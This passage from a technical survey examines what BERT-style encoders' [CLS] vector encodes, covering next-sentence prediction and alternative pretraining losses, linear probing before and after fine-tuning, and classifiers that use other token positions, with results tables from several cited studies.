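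| Sentence order | Right or reversed order | 79.1 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| FastSent variant | Match between [CLS] and the neighbour's token vectors | 80.0 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| Quick Thoughts variant | Which of many texts comes next | 80.3 | 63.5 | 55.6 |

NSP had the lowest average. The two tasks that involve predicting which segment comes first, adjacent sentence and sentence order, raised RTE by 5 to 8 points but lowered CoLA by 7 to 9. Learning how passages follow one another seems to help with inference between sentences, while judging grammar may depend on details that these tasks do not train C to retain.

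The best result came from a variant of Quick Thoughts, an older method for learning sentence embeddings. Suppose a batch has 32 texts, of which numbers 17 to 32 continue numbers 1 to 16. The encoder processes each text separately and produces a [CLS] vector for it. For each of the first 16 texts, the model then has to pick the right continuation from the other 16 by the cosine similarity of the [CLS] vectors. In the usual form of such a loss, the probability that text j continues text i is

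p(j | i) = exp(cos(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(Cᵢ, Cₖ))

where k runs over all 16 candidates. A choice among 16 is worth 4 bits instead of one, and larger batches make it harder still.

Two other differences from NSP matter more for sentence embeddings. In NSP, the two segments share one input, so their tokens can attend to each other, and C encodes how the segments fit together. In the Quick Thoughts variant, each [CLS] vector has to encode its own text without access to the other. The loss also acts directly on cosine similarity, which people later use to compare sentences. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz think this draws texts on similar topics together and makes their vectors easier to tell apart.

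The gain of 1.5 points over MLM is well above the variation they measured between runs, but it rests on one run of each model. That MLM run scored 78.8, higher than any of the five repeated runs, so the true advantage could be larger. They also pretrained a model that combined MLM with Quick Thoughts, sentence order and one task on the token vectors. It averaged 80.60 over five runs, against 78.13 for MLM alone.

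A direct loss on [CLS] can therefore accompany better fine-tuning results, and the weakness lies in NSP rather than in training the first position. Still, a higher GLUE score doesn't prove that the [CLS] vector improved. The combined model's token-level task is to predict how characteristic each word is of its document. This task doesn't use [CLS], but on its own it raised the GLUE average to 79.4, more than sentence order did. Any of these losses may improve the weights that all positions share.

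### Tasks with few labelled examples

The case against NSP is weakest when labelled data is scarce. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) pretrained base-sized encoders on the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English. They expected a second loss to extract more from such a small corpus. Scores on the four GLUE tasks in their main comparison averaged 88.2 with MLM alone, 88.6 with NSP and 88.3 with sentence-order prediction, and they concluded that NSP is unnecessary.

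In the fuller results in the appendix, however, the average over 14 tasks was higher with NSP (76.7) or sentence order (76.2) than with MLM alone (73.6). Much of the difference comes from tasks with small training sets. NSP raised accuracy from 59.2% to 72.0% on COPA, a task with 800 training examples in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. It raised RTE from 60.7% to 66.5%, and CommitmentBank, an inference task with 250 training examples, from 76.1% to 82.9%. On the large tasks MNLI and QNLI, the differences were 0.3 points or less.

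Small tasks also have small test sets (COPA's has 100 questions), and Samuel and colleagues pretrained each model only once, so their five runs per task vary only the fine-tuning. But they pretrained three more encoders with MLM alone, for twice, half and a quarter of the usual number of steps, and these averaged between 73.2 and 73.4. The four separate MLM models score within half a point of one another, and the NSP model scores three points higher. Chance differences between pretraining runs are unlikely to explain that gap.

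In the same study, Samuel and colleagues tested their models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb about inference fail, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words agree. The model with NSP scored 60.5%, against 64.4% for MLM alone and 64.2% for the sentence-order model. This fits the idea that NSP encourages shortcuts, since a model that has learned to treat shared vocabulary as a sign of a match might well misjudge such pairs more often.

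It would make sense for NSP to help on small tasks. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples can teach the first position to summarise almost anything, but with only a few hundred it has to rely more on what that position already encodes from pretraining. The RTE result in *SpanBERT* agrees with this, but Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found that NSP lowered their RTE score from 60.6% to 58.1%. None of these studies varied the amount of labelled data while keeping the task the same.

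Sun and colleagues, whose *NSP-BERT* uses the pretrained NSP decision as a classifier, also fine-tuned BERT-large with 16 labelled examples per class, either keeping the output layer that NSP had trained or starting with a new one. On SST-2, average accuracy was 86.8% with the old layer and 83.8% with the new one. On three other sets of short opinion texts, the old layer was better by 6 to 11 points, and its results varied much less between training samples. What the model had learned from NSP was therefore a useful starting point for these tasks, even though they have nothing to do with the order of segments.

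### The NSP decision without fine-tuning

Nearly all the scores above come from fine-tuned encoders. They show whether NSP gives fine-tuning a better starting point, not what the frozen [CLS] vector contains. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, so two encoders could have very different [CLS] vectors after pretraining and still reach the same score. Samuel and colleagues did test frozen encoders, but they used the vectors of words and phrases rather than [CLS]. NSP made no difference in those tests (95.3% with and without it).

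The NSP-BERT results without any training do concern the frozen C, since the NSP decision depends only on C. Sun and colleagues compared NSP-BERT with a method that uses the same BERT-large model but fills in a hidden word, so its answer comes from a token vector. For example, the model would classify a news item by completing "A [blank] news" with one of the topics. "Largest class" is the accuracy from always giving the most common answer.

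| Task | Largest class | Hidden word | NSP decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! (ten topics) | 10.0 | 25.6 | 47.0 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 49.0 | 67.6 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 51.6 | 55.6 |
| MNLI | 32.7 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

The NSP decision identified topics far better than predicting the hidden word did, so the frozen C must carry considerable topic information when the input includes a candidate topic. Lan and colleagues' account predicts this. When Devlin and colleagues removed NSP, performance fell most on QNLI, which also fits that account because a sentence that answers a question usually shares the question's subject and some of its words.

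Matching topics helps little on RTE and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, because a sentence and its contradiction share a topic. On RTE, the NSP decision did only slightly better than always guessing the most common class, and on MNLI it did clearly worse than the hidden-word method.

Scores in these tests depend heavily on the wording of the added segment, so a low score doesn't prove that C lacks the information. On Chinese product reviews, a base-sized Chinese BERT got 54.6% right when the added segment was only a word for "good" or "bad", and 86.9% when it was a full sentence about the purchase. The tests also can't be run on an encoder pretrained on MLM alone, because it has no NSP decision to use, so they show what a C trained with NSP can support but not how much of that would be missing without NSP.

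### What trains [CLS] when NSP is gone

Builders of new encoders still rely on the fine-tuning results. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025), for example, describes patent-text encoders that follow ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style design. Their pretraining uses MLM alone because earlier work had found little benefit from NSP. It masks 30% of the tokens instead of BERT's 15%, which doubles the number of word predictions per input. None of the added predictions uses the [CLS] vector, provided that the masking skips the first position as it does in BERT.

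In an encoder pretrained without next-sentence prediction, the final [CLS] vector has no training target of its own, so MLM shapes it only indirectly, through the shared weights and the lower layers. The vector may still contain a lot of information about the text, and researchers have probed RoBERTa's first token to find out how much. But nothing in pretraining rewards the model for collecting a summary there. If a software library adds a pooler to such an encoder, the pooler's weights are random until someone fine-tunes them, so the frozen encoder's pooler output is a random transformation of the [CLS] vector.

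## Probing [CLS] before and after fine-tuning

A linear probe tests what the frozen [CLS] vector contains, and repeating the test on a fine-tuned copy of the encoder shows what fine-tuning changed. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed the base-sized versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, probes generally did better on the mean of the token vectors than on [CLS]. Fine-tuning on a related task improved the [CLS] results, but rarely beyond those for the mean before fine-tuning.

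### Three probing tasks

Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder separately on four tasks: CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?), SST-2 (is the film review positive?), RTE (does one sentence follow from the other?) and SQuAD 1.1 (which words of the passage answer the question?). They then froze these encoders and the original pretrained ones, and trained logistic-regression probes on every layer, from the input embeddings (layer 0) to layer 12. Half of the probes used the vector at the first position, and half used the mean of the vectors at all positions. Mosbach and colleagues report 390 probes on 12 models, but five versions of each of the three encoders, 13 layers, three probing tasks and two kinds of vector would require 1,170.

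The probing tasks come from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence embeddings. In each task, half of the sentences are intact and half are altered. The probe uses a sentence's vector to classify it as intact or altered, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Intact | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words ("bigram shift") | the cat sat on the mat | the cat on sat the mat |
| Swapped clauses ("coordination inversion") | the glass broke and I cut myself | I cut myself and the glass broke |
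| Replaced word ("semantic odd man out") | she poured the milk into a glass | she poured the milk into a sentence |

The clause example comes from *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021), and the other two are simple illustrations. Swapping two neighbouring words usually breaks the grammar, while swapping the clauses leaves it intact and only makes the order of events seem odd. Detecting the replaced word requires information about which nouns and verbs fit the context.

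### What the frozen [CLS] vector contains in each layer

Mosbach and colleagues show the accuracies of the frozen encoders only as curves. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) gives exact figures for BERT on ten SentEval tasks, using the [CLS] vector of every layer. It uses the uncased base model, which converts all text to lower case, while Mosbach and colleagues used the cased one. The table shows six of the tasks. The "length" task is to predict which length range a sentence falls into, and the "word" task is to predict which of 1,000 given words it contains. The bottom row is for a BERT with random weights.

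| Layer | Length | Word | Tense | Swapped words | Swapped clauses | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 24.9 | 82.2 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 96.2 | 66.5 | 86.6 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 55.8 |
| 6 | 88.4 | 63.5 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| 12 | 69.5 | 49.1 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 65.2 |
| 12, untrained | 90.9 | 0.1 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.9 |

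The frozen [CLS] vector contains a good deal of information about a single sentence, even though next-sentence prediction (NSP) never trained it on single sentences. A probe on the last layer correctly predicts the tense of the main verb in nine sentences out of ten and identifies the right word out of 1,000 in about half. Superficial properties such as length become harder to recover in higher layers, while word order and whether individual words fit the sentence become easier to recover.

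In the ALBERT experiments, a model trained on NSP could not tell whether two segments were in the right order, which left open whether the [CLS] vector contains information about order. In the swapped-clause test, a probe on BERT's [CLS] vector correctly identifies the order of two clauses in about three sentences out of four. Clauses joined by "and" are not the same as separate passages, but the result shows that the vector does contain some information about order, even if the NSP decision does not depend on it.

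With enough parameters and labelled examples, a probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself from vectors that contain little more than the identity of the words. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks to name a word's part of speech from its BERT vector. The F1 score was 97.5 with the pretrained encoder and still 83.9 with an encoder whose weights were random. A score in the eighties on this test would therefore be very little evidence that pretraining had taught the encoder about parts of speech.

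Jawahar and colleagues' untrained BERT provides a check on the same problem. It predicted length better than the trained model did, so that ability does not come from pretraining. On Mosbach and colleagues' three tasks, it did no better than guessing, so the trained model's accuracies on them must depend on what it learned. A linear probe also has little capacity to learn a task by itself, since for a yes-or-no question it fits only one weight for each of the vector's 768 numbers, plus a constant.

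### The mean before fine-tuning

Mohebbi and colleagues compared the [CLS] vector with the mean of all other token vectors, excluding padding, in the same uncased model. The table shows accuracy with the mean minus accuracy with [CLS], in percentage points. The "object number" task is to predict whether the object of the main verb is singular or plural.

| Layer | Tense | Object number | Swapped words | Swapped clauses |
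|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | +6 | +19 | +2 |
| 6 | −1 | +6 | +8 | +2 |
| 9 | 0 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| 12 | 0 | +5 | +2 | −3 |

For swapped words, the token vectors contain the information first, and [CLS] picks up most of it in later layers. The mean of the token vectors reached 84% in layer 3, but [CLS] did not reach that level until layer 8. This agrees with Brunner and colleagues' finding that [CLS] takes in context slowly.

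On swapped clauses, [CLS] beat the mean by 1 to 4 points from layer 8 onwards. Mosbach and colleagues report that the mean was better for all three encoders on all three tasks, although its lead on this task was small for BERT and ALBERT. Differences in the BERT versions or the probes' settings could easily explain a disagreement of this size. In both experiments, BERT's [CLS] vector was about as informative as the mean on the order of clauses.

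*Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings* (Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, 2019) compared the mean of the token vectors with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each of the 768 numbers across all tokens. It did not test [CLS], although Mosbach and colleagues cite it as agreeing that the mean beats [CLS]. With vectors from the second-to-last layer of multilingual BERT, the mean scored higher than max pooling on all nine probing tasks in both English and Polish. In English, for example, it reached 82.1% against 72.7% on sentence length and 90.9% against 89.3% on tense. These results show that averaging preserves more than max pooling, but not how either compares with [CLS].

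They also left out the swapped-words task because Polish word order is so free that many of the altered sentences would still be acceptable. The task tests knowledge of English word order, so its results may not carry over to other languages.

### Which tokens carry the information

Mohebbi and colleagues also traced their probes' answers back to individual tokens. For a probe on the mean vector m, let y be the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The score of token i, with vector hᵢ, is

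scoreᵢ = (∂y/∂m) · hᵢ

The gradient ∂y/∂m is the direction in which moving m makes the correct answer more probable, and a token scores high if its vector points in that direction. For example, if the gradient is (1, −1), tokens with vectors (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2) score 2, 0 and −2.

The information was concentrated in a few tokens, which varied with the property. For tense, they were the word endings "-ed" and "-s", which BERT's tokeniser often splits off as separate tokens. For the grammatical number of the object, they were "a", "an" and the plural "-s". In the higher layers, the full stop and [SEP] contributed most to estimates of sentence length. When two words were swapped, their scores rose sharply, and in sentences with two clauses, the joining words "and" and "but" were among the highest-scoring tokens.

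Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed this for the two swapping tasks without using a classifier. They measured the cosine distance between each token's vectors in the intact and altered sentences. Swapping two words changed the vectors of those words far more than the others. Swapping two clauses changed the vector of "and" or "but", while the other words' vectors stayed nearly the same. Since this comparison involves no training, the probe cannot have produced the effect. The token scores were also fairly stable when they trained the probes on only a tenth of the data. Averaged over the layers, the correlation with the original scores was 0.84 for swapped words and 0.63 for swapped clauses.

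This helps to explain why the mean is a strong baseline. Whichever token carries the property, its vector is part of the mean, and a probe can learn to amplify it, whereas [CLS] contains the property only if attention has brought it there. But averaging dilutes a signal that is in a single token. In a sentence of 12 tokens, the vector of "and" is only a twelfth of the mean, while attention could give it a much larger weight in [CLS]. That may be why [CLS] was slightly ahead on swapped clauses in the upper layers. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though, because the signal for swapped words is also in a few tokens, and the mean was ahead on swapped words in every layer.

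### RoBERTa's first token and the missing sentence-level task

Mosbach and colleagues found that RoBERTa's first-token vector was much worse than BERT's and ALBERT's at detecting swapped clauses, but the mean of RoBERTa's token vectors did better than any other vector in the comparison. They attribute this to RoBERTa's pretraining, which, unlike BERT's and ALBERT's, had no sentence-level task to train the first position.

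The three encoders also differ in other ways, but these differences do not explain the pattern well. RoBERTa trained for longer and on more text, which should help rather than hurt, and seems to have helped RoBERTa's mean. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. This might make ALBERT worse, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute its low scores on replaced words to weight sharing, but it does not explain why RoBERTa's first token falls behind. Since the information is present in RoBERTa's other tokens, the cause must be something that affects the first position in particular, and the missing task is the obvious candidate.

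It is less clear why the weakness shows up on this task. RoBERTa scored highest of the three encoders in all layers on replaced words, which would be surprising if its first position had never learned to summarise. Perhaps sentence-level tasks mainly teach [CLS] how one stretch of text follows another. That would fit ALBERT, which was pretrained to detect reversed segments. It fits BERT less well, because NSP rewards a model for noticing changes of topic, and two clauses have the same topic in either order.

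A more recent comparison also counts against the broad version of the explanation. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared the [CLS] vector, the mean of the ordinary tokens and the vector of one randomly chosen token on 216 probing tasks. They used multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, four encoders released between 2018 and 2021. On tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning, the mean most often scored best in every encoder. On reasoning and discourse tasks, the random token often scored best, but the scores varied so little that all were probably close to the baseline.

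ELECTRA also has no sentence-level pretraining task. It learns to detect which tokens a second, smaller model has replaced. On tasks testing word forms, syntax and meaning, its [CLS] vector scored nearly as high on average as the mean of its token vectors, and much higher than the vector of a random token. An encoder can therefore form a useful summary at the first position without NSP or a similar task. But these scores are averages over many tasks, and ELECTRA's [CLS] might still do poorly on the order of clauses.

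Determining how the sentence-level loss affects what [CLS] encodes would require probing [CLS] in two encoders that differ only in that loss. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz pretrained such a pair to separate the effect of the next-sentence prediction (NSP) loss from that of splitting the input into two segments, but they compared the encoders on fine-tuned tasks rather than by probing [CLS].

### Vectors that differ but contain the same information

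Nastase and Merlo also measured the cosine similarity between the [CLS] vector and the mean of the token vectors in the same sentence. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, the two vectors were almost at right angles, although their probing scores were similar. In XLM-RoBERTa, they pointed in nearly the same direction, but their scores on the same task were often very different.

The ELECTRA result is possible because two vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still encode the same property. Suppose a sentence with a plural subject has the [CLS] vector (10, 0, 1) and the mean vector (0, 10, 1), and that the last number in both is −1 when the subject is singular. The cosine similarity of the two plural vectors is 1/101, or about 0.01, but a probe that uses only the last number could tell perfectly from either vector whether the subject is singular or plural.

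In a further test, a small network had to compress a sentence's vector into five numbers and use them to find another sentence with the same pattern of noun, prepositional and verb phrases. The data consisted of 4,004 English sentences with 14 patterns. For BERT and ELECTRA, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others, so [CLS] and the mean must encode the relevant clues in much the same way. The random token did better than [CLS] in both encoders. The network failed with DeBERTa-v3, although probes on the same encoder did well on other syntactic tasks. The failure may therefore be due more to how DeBERTa-v3 arranges the information than to whether the information is there.

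### Changes after fine-tuning

Mosbach and colleagues repeated their probes on the fine-tuned encoders. Accuracy in the lower layers usually changed by less than a percentage point. The table gives the average change for layers 7 to 12, in percentage points, with [CLS] before the slash and mean pooling after it.

| Probing task | Encoder | CoLA | SST-2 | RTE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | BERT | +4.73 / +1.45 | −4.63 / −3.24 | −0.39 / −0.31 | −1.50 / −1.66 |
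| | RoBERTa | +5.35 / +1.74 | −7.22 / −4.87 | +0.44 / −1.32 | −4.33 / −3.09 |
| | ALBERT | +3.39 / +0.66 | −5.15 / −2.73 | −0.43 / −0.82 | −3.46 / −3.11 |
| Swapped clauses | BERT | +1.90 / +0.29 | −1.15 / −0.85 | −0.36 / +0.13 | +0.56 / +0.10 |
| | RoBERTa | +1.84 / +0.02 | −0.63 / −3.83 | +3.27 / −0.48 | +0.50 / +0.05 |
| | ALBERT | −1.53 / −1.19 | −2.87 / −1.53 | −0.44 / −0.38 | +0.92 / −0.27 |
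| Replaced word | BERT | +0.26 / −0.29 | −1.28 / −1.09 | +0.38 / +0.01 | −1.89 / −1.73 |
| | RoBERTa | +1.05 / −0.55 | −2.40 / −3.61 | +1.22 / −1.96 | −3.01 / −3.58 |
| | ALBERT | −1.39 / −1.40 | −2.75 / −2.82 | +0.17 / −0.85 | −2.91 / −3.18 |

The largest gains are for swapped words after fine-tuning on CoLA. This makes sense because most of the unacceptable sentences in CoLA have faulty syntax, and a sentence with two swapped words usually has too. The encoders may have learned more about word order from fine-tuning.

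The figures for the mean make this doubtful. BERT's [CLS] vector gained 4.73 points, but the mean gained only 1.45. If the token vectors had gained much information about word order, the mean should have improved by a similar amount. The improved [CLS] vector also did not do significantly better than the mean of the encoder before fine-tuning. It seems more likely that most of the information was already in the other tokens and that fine-tuning brought it to the first position, where the new classifier could use it.

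Suppose, for example, that swapping "on" and "sat" already changes their vectors before fine-tuning, but [CLS] attends to them only weakly. A probe on the mean of the token vectors can detect the swap, while a probe on [CLS] mostly cannot. If fine-tuning then increases the attention from [CLS] to such words, the probe on [CLS] improves, even though the encoder detects nothing new.

RoBERTa is the clearest case. After fine-tuning on the small RTE set, its first-token vector gained 3.27 points on swapped clauses, while the mean lost 0.48. RoBERTa's first token had been weakest on this task, and the short training run made up part of the deficit.

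The mean does not capture everything in the token vectors, which limits this argument. Two tokens could carry signals that cancel out when a probe adds them, and fine-tuning might let [CLS] use both. The mean also gained a little on swapped words in all three encoders, so the encoders may have learned something new from CoLA. The mean's gain, which is between a fifth and a third of the gain for [CLS], is a rough guide to how much they learned.

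### Attention and perplexity

If fine-tuning moves information to the first position, attention from that position should change. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA in two ways, once with a classifier on the first-token vector and once with a classifier on the mean. They then measured the entropy of the attention weights from the first token,

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

which is highest when the weights are spread evenly over the sentence. With the classifier on the first token, the entropy rose considerably in the last three layers. With the classifier on the mean, it hardly changed, and in the last layer it fell.

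Entropy can miss a change in attention. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same entropy as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, although most of the attention has moved to a different token. Mosbach and colleagues therefore also computed the earth mover's distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which measures how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance was largest in layers 11 and 12 of the model whose classifier used the first token, and much smaller in the other model.

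Both results fit the idea that [CLS] learns to gather information from more of the sentence when the classifier depends on it. However, they come from one encoder and one task, and a large attention weight contributes little when the vector it multiplies is short. Mosbach and colleagues did not measure vector lengths or change the attention to see whether the gain disappeared.

They also checked how much fine-tuning had changed the other tokens. They attached the pretraining output layer, which predicts hidden words, to each fine-tuned encoder and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose for both BERT and RoBERTa, and it rose more after fine-tuning on SST-2 than on CoLA. Most of the increase came from the last few layers, which they tested by putting the pretrained versions of those layers back.

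This fits the idea that fine-tuning on CoLA mostly redirects information, while fine-tuning on SST-2 changes the token vectors more deeply. But perplexity measures only how well the new vectors suit an output layer trained on the old ones. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every vector, the old output layer would fail, but a newly trained probe would do as well as before.

Some of the larger change after SST-2 may also come from more updates, since one pass through SST-2 covers about 67,000 examples, while three passes through CoLA cover about 26,000. That can't be the only reason, because fine-tuning on SQuAD, which has 87,000 training examples, reduced BERT's accuracy on swapped words much less than fine-tuning on SST-2 did.

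### Lower accuracy and lost information

Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered the accuracy of every encoder on every probing task. On the swapped-words task, BERT lost 4.63 points when the probe used [CLS] and 3.24 when it used the mean of the token vectors. Since both fell, the information did not just move from [CLS] to other positions. Swapping two words in a film review usually doesn't change whether it is positive or negative, so classifying sentiment requires little information about word order.

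A linear probe can fail on a property that the vector still contains, so its failure after fine-tuning does not show that the information was erased. Suppose intact sentences have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and altered ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe can classify all four vectors correctly. Multiplying the two numbers in each vector does separate them, because the product is 1 for intact sentences and −1 for altered ones. Mosbach and colleagues express the same reservation about their own results.

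A probe's accuracy can fall after fine-tuning even when vectors with different labels stay linearly separable. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained a small neural network to predict a preposition's function in its sentence from its vector, choosing among 40 labels. With vectors from BERT-base before fine-tuning, the network got 87.75% right. After they fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, a new network got 83.24%.

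Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, and fine-tuning had moved the groups of prepositions closer together. Each of the 40 labels ended up closer to its nearest neighbour. Hyperplanes could still separate the labels in the data, but the gaps were narrower, so a classifier made more mistakes on new examples. Sentiment training may have affected information about word order in a similar way. The accuracies Mosbach and colleagues report don't show whether that information is gone, is in a form that a linear probe misses, or is still separable but with narrower gaps.

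### Which layers change

Merchant and colleagues studied the whole encoder rather than single properties. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI (inference), SQuAD and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens, about 12.5 million values, once with the pretrained vectors and once with the fine-tuned ones. The correlation between the two sets of values measures how far fine-tuning preserved the arrangement of the token vectors.

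The layers near the input hardly changed on any task. On MNLI, the correlation in layer 11 was still 0.84. The SQuAD model resembled the pretrained one up to layer 7 and then diverged quickly, and the parsing model changed from layer 4 or 5 onwards. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning gave matching results. On MNLI, accuracy fell significantly only when the frozen layers included the last two.

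The 5,000 tokens were chosen at random, so few can have been [CLS], and these figures describe [CLS] only indirectly. But fine-tuning on MNLI trains a classifier on the [CLS] vector, and in the freezing experiment a couple of trainable layers were enough to prepare that vector for a large inference task. Mosbach and colleagues' probes and attention measurements point to the same part of the network.

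Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the vectors of the task's own texts much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. SentEval's sentences don't come from the film reviews or grammar examples used for fine-tuning, so probes on them may understate how much [CLS] changes on those kinds of text.

Merchant and colleagues' probes, which used word vectors, mostly lost 0.5 to 2 points after fine-tuning. They conclude that BERT keeps its linguistic information, which sounds more optimistic than Mosbach and colleagues' account, but the two sets of measurements are similar. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered BERT's scores by 1.5 to 3 points on most of Merchant and colleagues' syntactic tasks, and by 1.5 points on Mosbach and colleagues' test of detecting swapped words from [CLS]. The large losses came from fine-tuning on SST-2, which Merchant and colleagues did not test.

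### How fine-tuning separates the classes

TREC-50 was the only one of Zhou and Srikumar's tasks that used the [CLS] vector. It has 5,452 training questions and 500 test questions, sorted into 50 types. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on it and trained a new classifier, a small neural network, on the [CLS] vectors from before and after fine-tuning.

They also grouped the vectors into clusters. Each cluster contains examples of only one type, and the clusters' regions must not overlap. With 50 types, 50 clusters would be ideal, because each type would then form a single region that a linear classifier could separate from the rest. More than 50 would mean that some types are split across several regions.

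| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 399 | 51 |
| Mini | 4 | 74.1 | 88.4 | 127 | 52 |
| Small | 4 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 113 | 51 |
| Medium | 8 | 80.7 | 89.8 | 110 | 52 |
| Base | 12 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 162 | 51 |

Before fine-tuning, the [CLS] vector of BERT-base can be used to classify questions into 50 types with 85% accuracy, although pretraining never involved sorting questions. But examples of the same type are scattered, and the 50 types form 162 clusters. Fine-tuning gathers them into almost exactly one cluster per type. It also raises accuracy by about 5 points for the base model and 16 for the tiny model, whose vectors were the most scattered before fine-tuning.

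On the four tasks that used word vectors, the labels were already linearly separable in BERT-base before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed them further apart. It also kept much of their arrangement. Even in the higher layers, the distances between labels before fine-tuning had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the distances afterwards. Zhou and Srikumar could not measure this for the [CLS] vectors of TREC-50, because the method requires exactly one cluster per label.

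A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Merchant and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts, such as words that two sentences share, even though probes can recover syntax from the models' vectors.

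## Classifiers that read other tokens instead of [CLS]

Probes show what information the [CLS] vector contains, but not whether a classifier needs to get it from that vector. Researchers have tested this by giving fine-tuned classifiers other vectors, removing tokens inside the network and swapping vectors between texts. Classifiers that use other tokens often do about as well as those that use [CLS]. Combining the [CLS] vector with vectors from other tokens or layers helps mainly when labelled examples are scarce.

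### Predicting from another position

*PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a fine-tuned BERT-base has to make its prediction from the first position. On SST-2, the film-review task, accuracy was 92.43% with [CLS] and on average 1.2 points lower with other positions. The standard deviation across positions was only 0.23 points, so the choice of position hardly mattered. The paper describes the differences on other datasets as minimal but gives no figures.

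This probably happens because all positions share the same weights. Although fine-tuning trains only the final [CLS] vector directly, if the last layers learn to collect evidence of sentiment there, they probably do much the same at other positions. Goyal and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new classifier for each position. If they reused the one trained on [CLS], the other vectors must represent sentiment in the same way as the [CLS] vector.

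Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, compared a classifier that used [CLS] with one that used two words chosen for the task. The classifiers had to decide whether an adjective names a typical property of a noun, as in "red strawberry", or not, as in "rotten strawberry". Each input paired a sentence containing the adjective with the same sentence without it. The two-word classifier joined the adjective's vector with the noun's vector from the sentence without the adjective. After fine-tuning, average accuracy over five splits of the data was 69.6% with [CLS] and 69.7% with the two words.

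A related dataset, AddOne, tests whether a sentence still follows after someone inserts an adjective, for example whether "our culture has changed" implies "our traditional culture has changed". The two-word classifier got 91.2% right, and the [CLS] classifier got only 14.7%. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that the usual [CLS] set-up is unsuitable for this kind of inference.

The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the [CLS] classifier predicted "yes" for every test example. Always predicting "no" would have scored 85.3%. Fine-tuning had evidently failed, which can happen for reasons unrelated to what [CLS] can encode. The researchers may have contributed to the failure by choosing the learning rate with the best F1 score on the "yes" cases, a measure that favors always predicting "yes" over always predicting "no". The two-word classifier also had an advantage in both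 tasks, because the researchers had identified the relevant words for it.

*Healing Powers of BERT* (2024) tests how well fine-tuning repairs a deliberately damaged BERT, and repeats its experiments with the average of all other tokens in place of [CLS]. The overall conclusions stayed the same, but some results fluctuated more. On one dataset, for example, a heavily damaged model did better than less damaged ones. The paper takes this as a sign that [CLS] is more robust, but a few irregular scores are weak evidence for that.

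### Adding layers and tokens to [CLS]

If fine-tuning leaves useful information outside the final [CLS] vector, a classifier with access to more of the network should do better. Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2025), in *MaxPoolBERT*, tried three ways of providing it, each with a plain linear classifier on top:

- The first takes the [CLS] vectors of the last three layers and keeps the largest value of each of the 768 numbers. For example, (1, 5), (3, 2) and (2, 4) would give (3, 5).
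- The second adds an attention layer with four heads after layer 12, in which only [CLS] attends to the other tokens. Its weights start at random values, so fine-tuning has to learn them from the labelled data.
- The full version, which gives the method its name, combines the two. It takes the maximum over the last three layers at every position, then lets [CLS] attend to the results.

They fine-tuned each version on nine GLUE tasks with three random seeds and evaluated it on the validation sets. The table orders the tasks by number of training examples. WNLI is a small inference task, STS-B asks how similar two sentences are, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same. The average also includes second scores for MRPC, QQP and MNLI.

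| Task | Training examples | Plain [CLS] | Maximum over layers | Extra attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 634 | 49.77 | 50.23 | 55.40 | 55.40 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.42 | 63.06 | 64.98 | 66.06 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 82.43 | 83.66 | 83.38 | 85.95 |
| STS-B | 5,750 | 88.47 | 88.97 | 88.04 | 88.22 |
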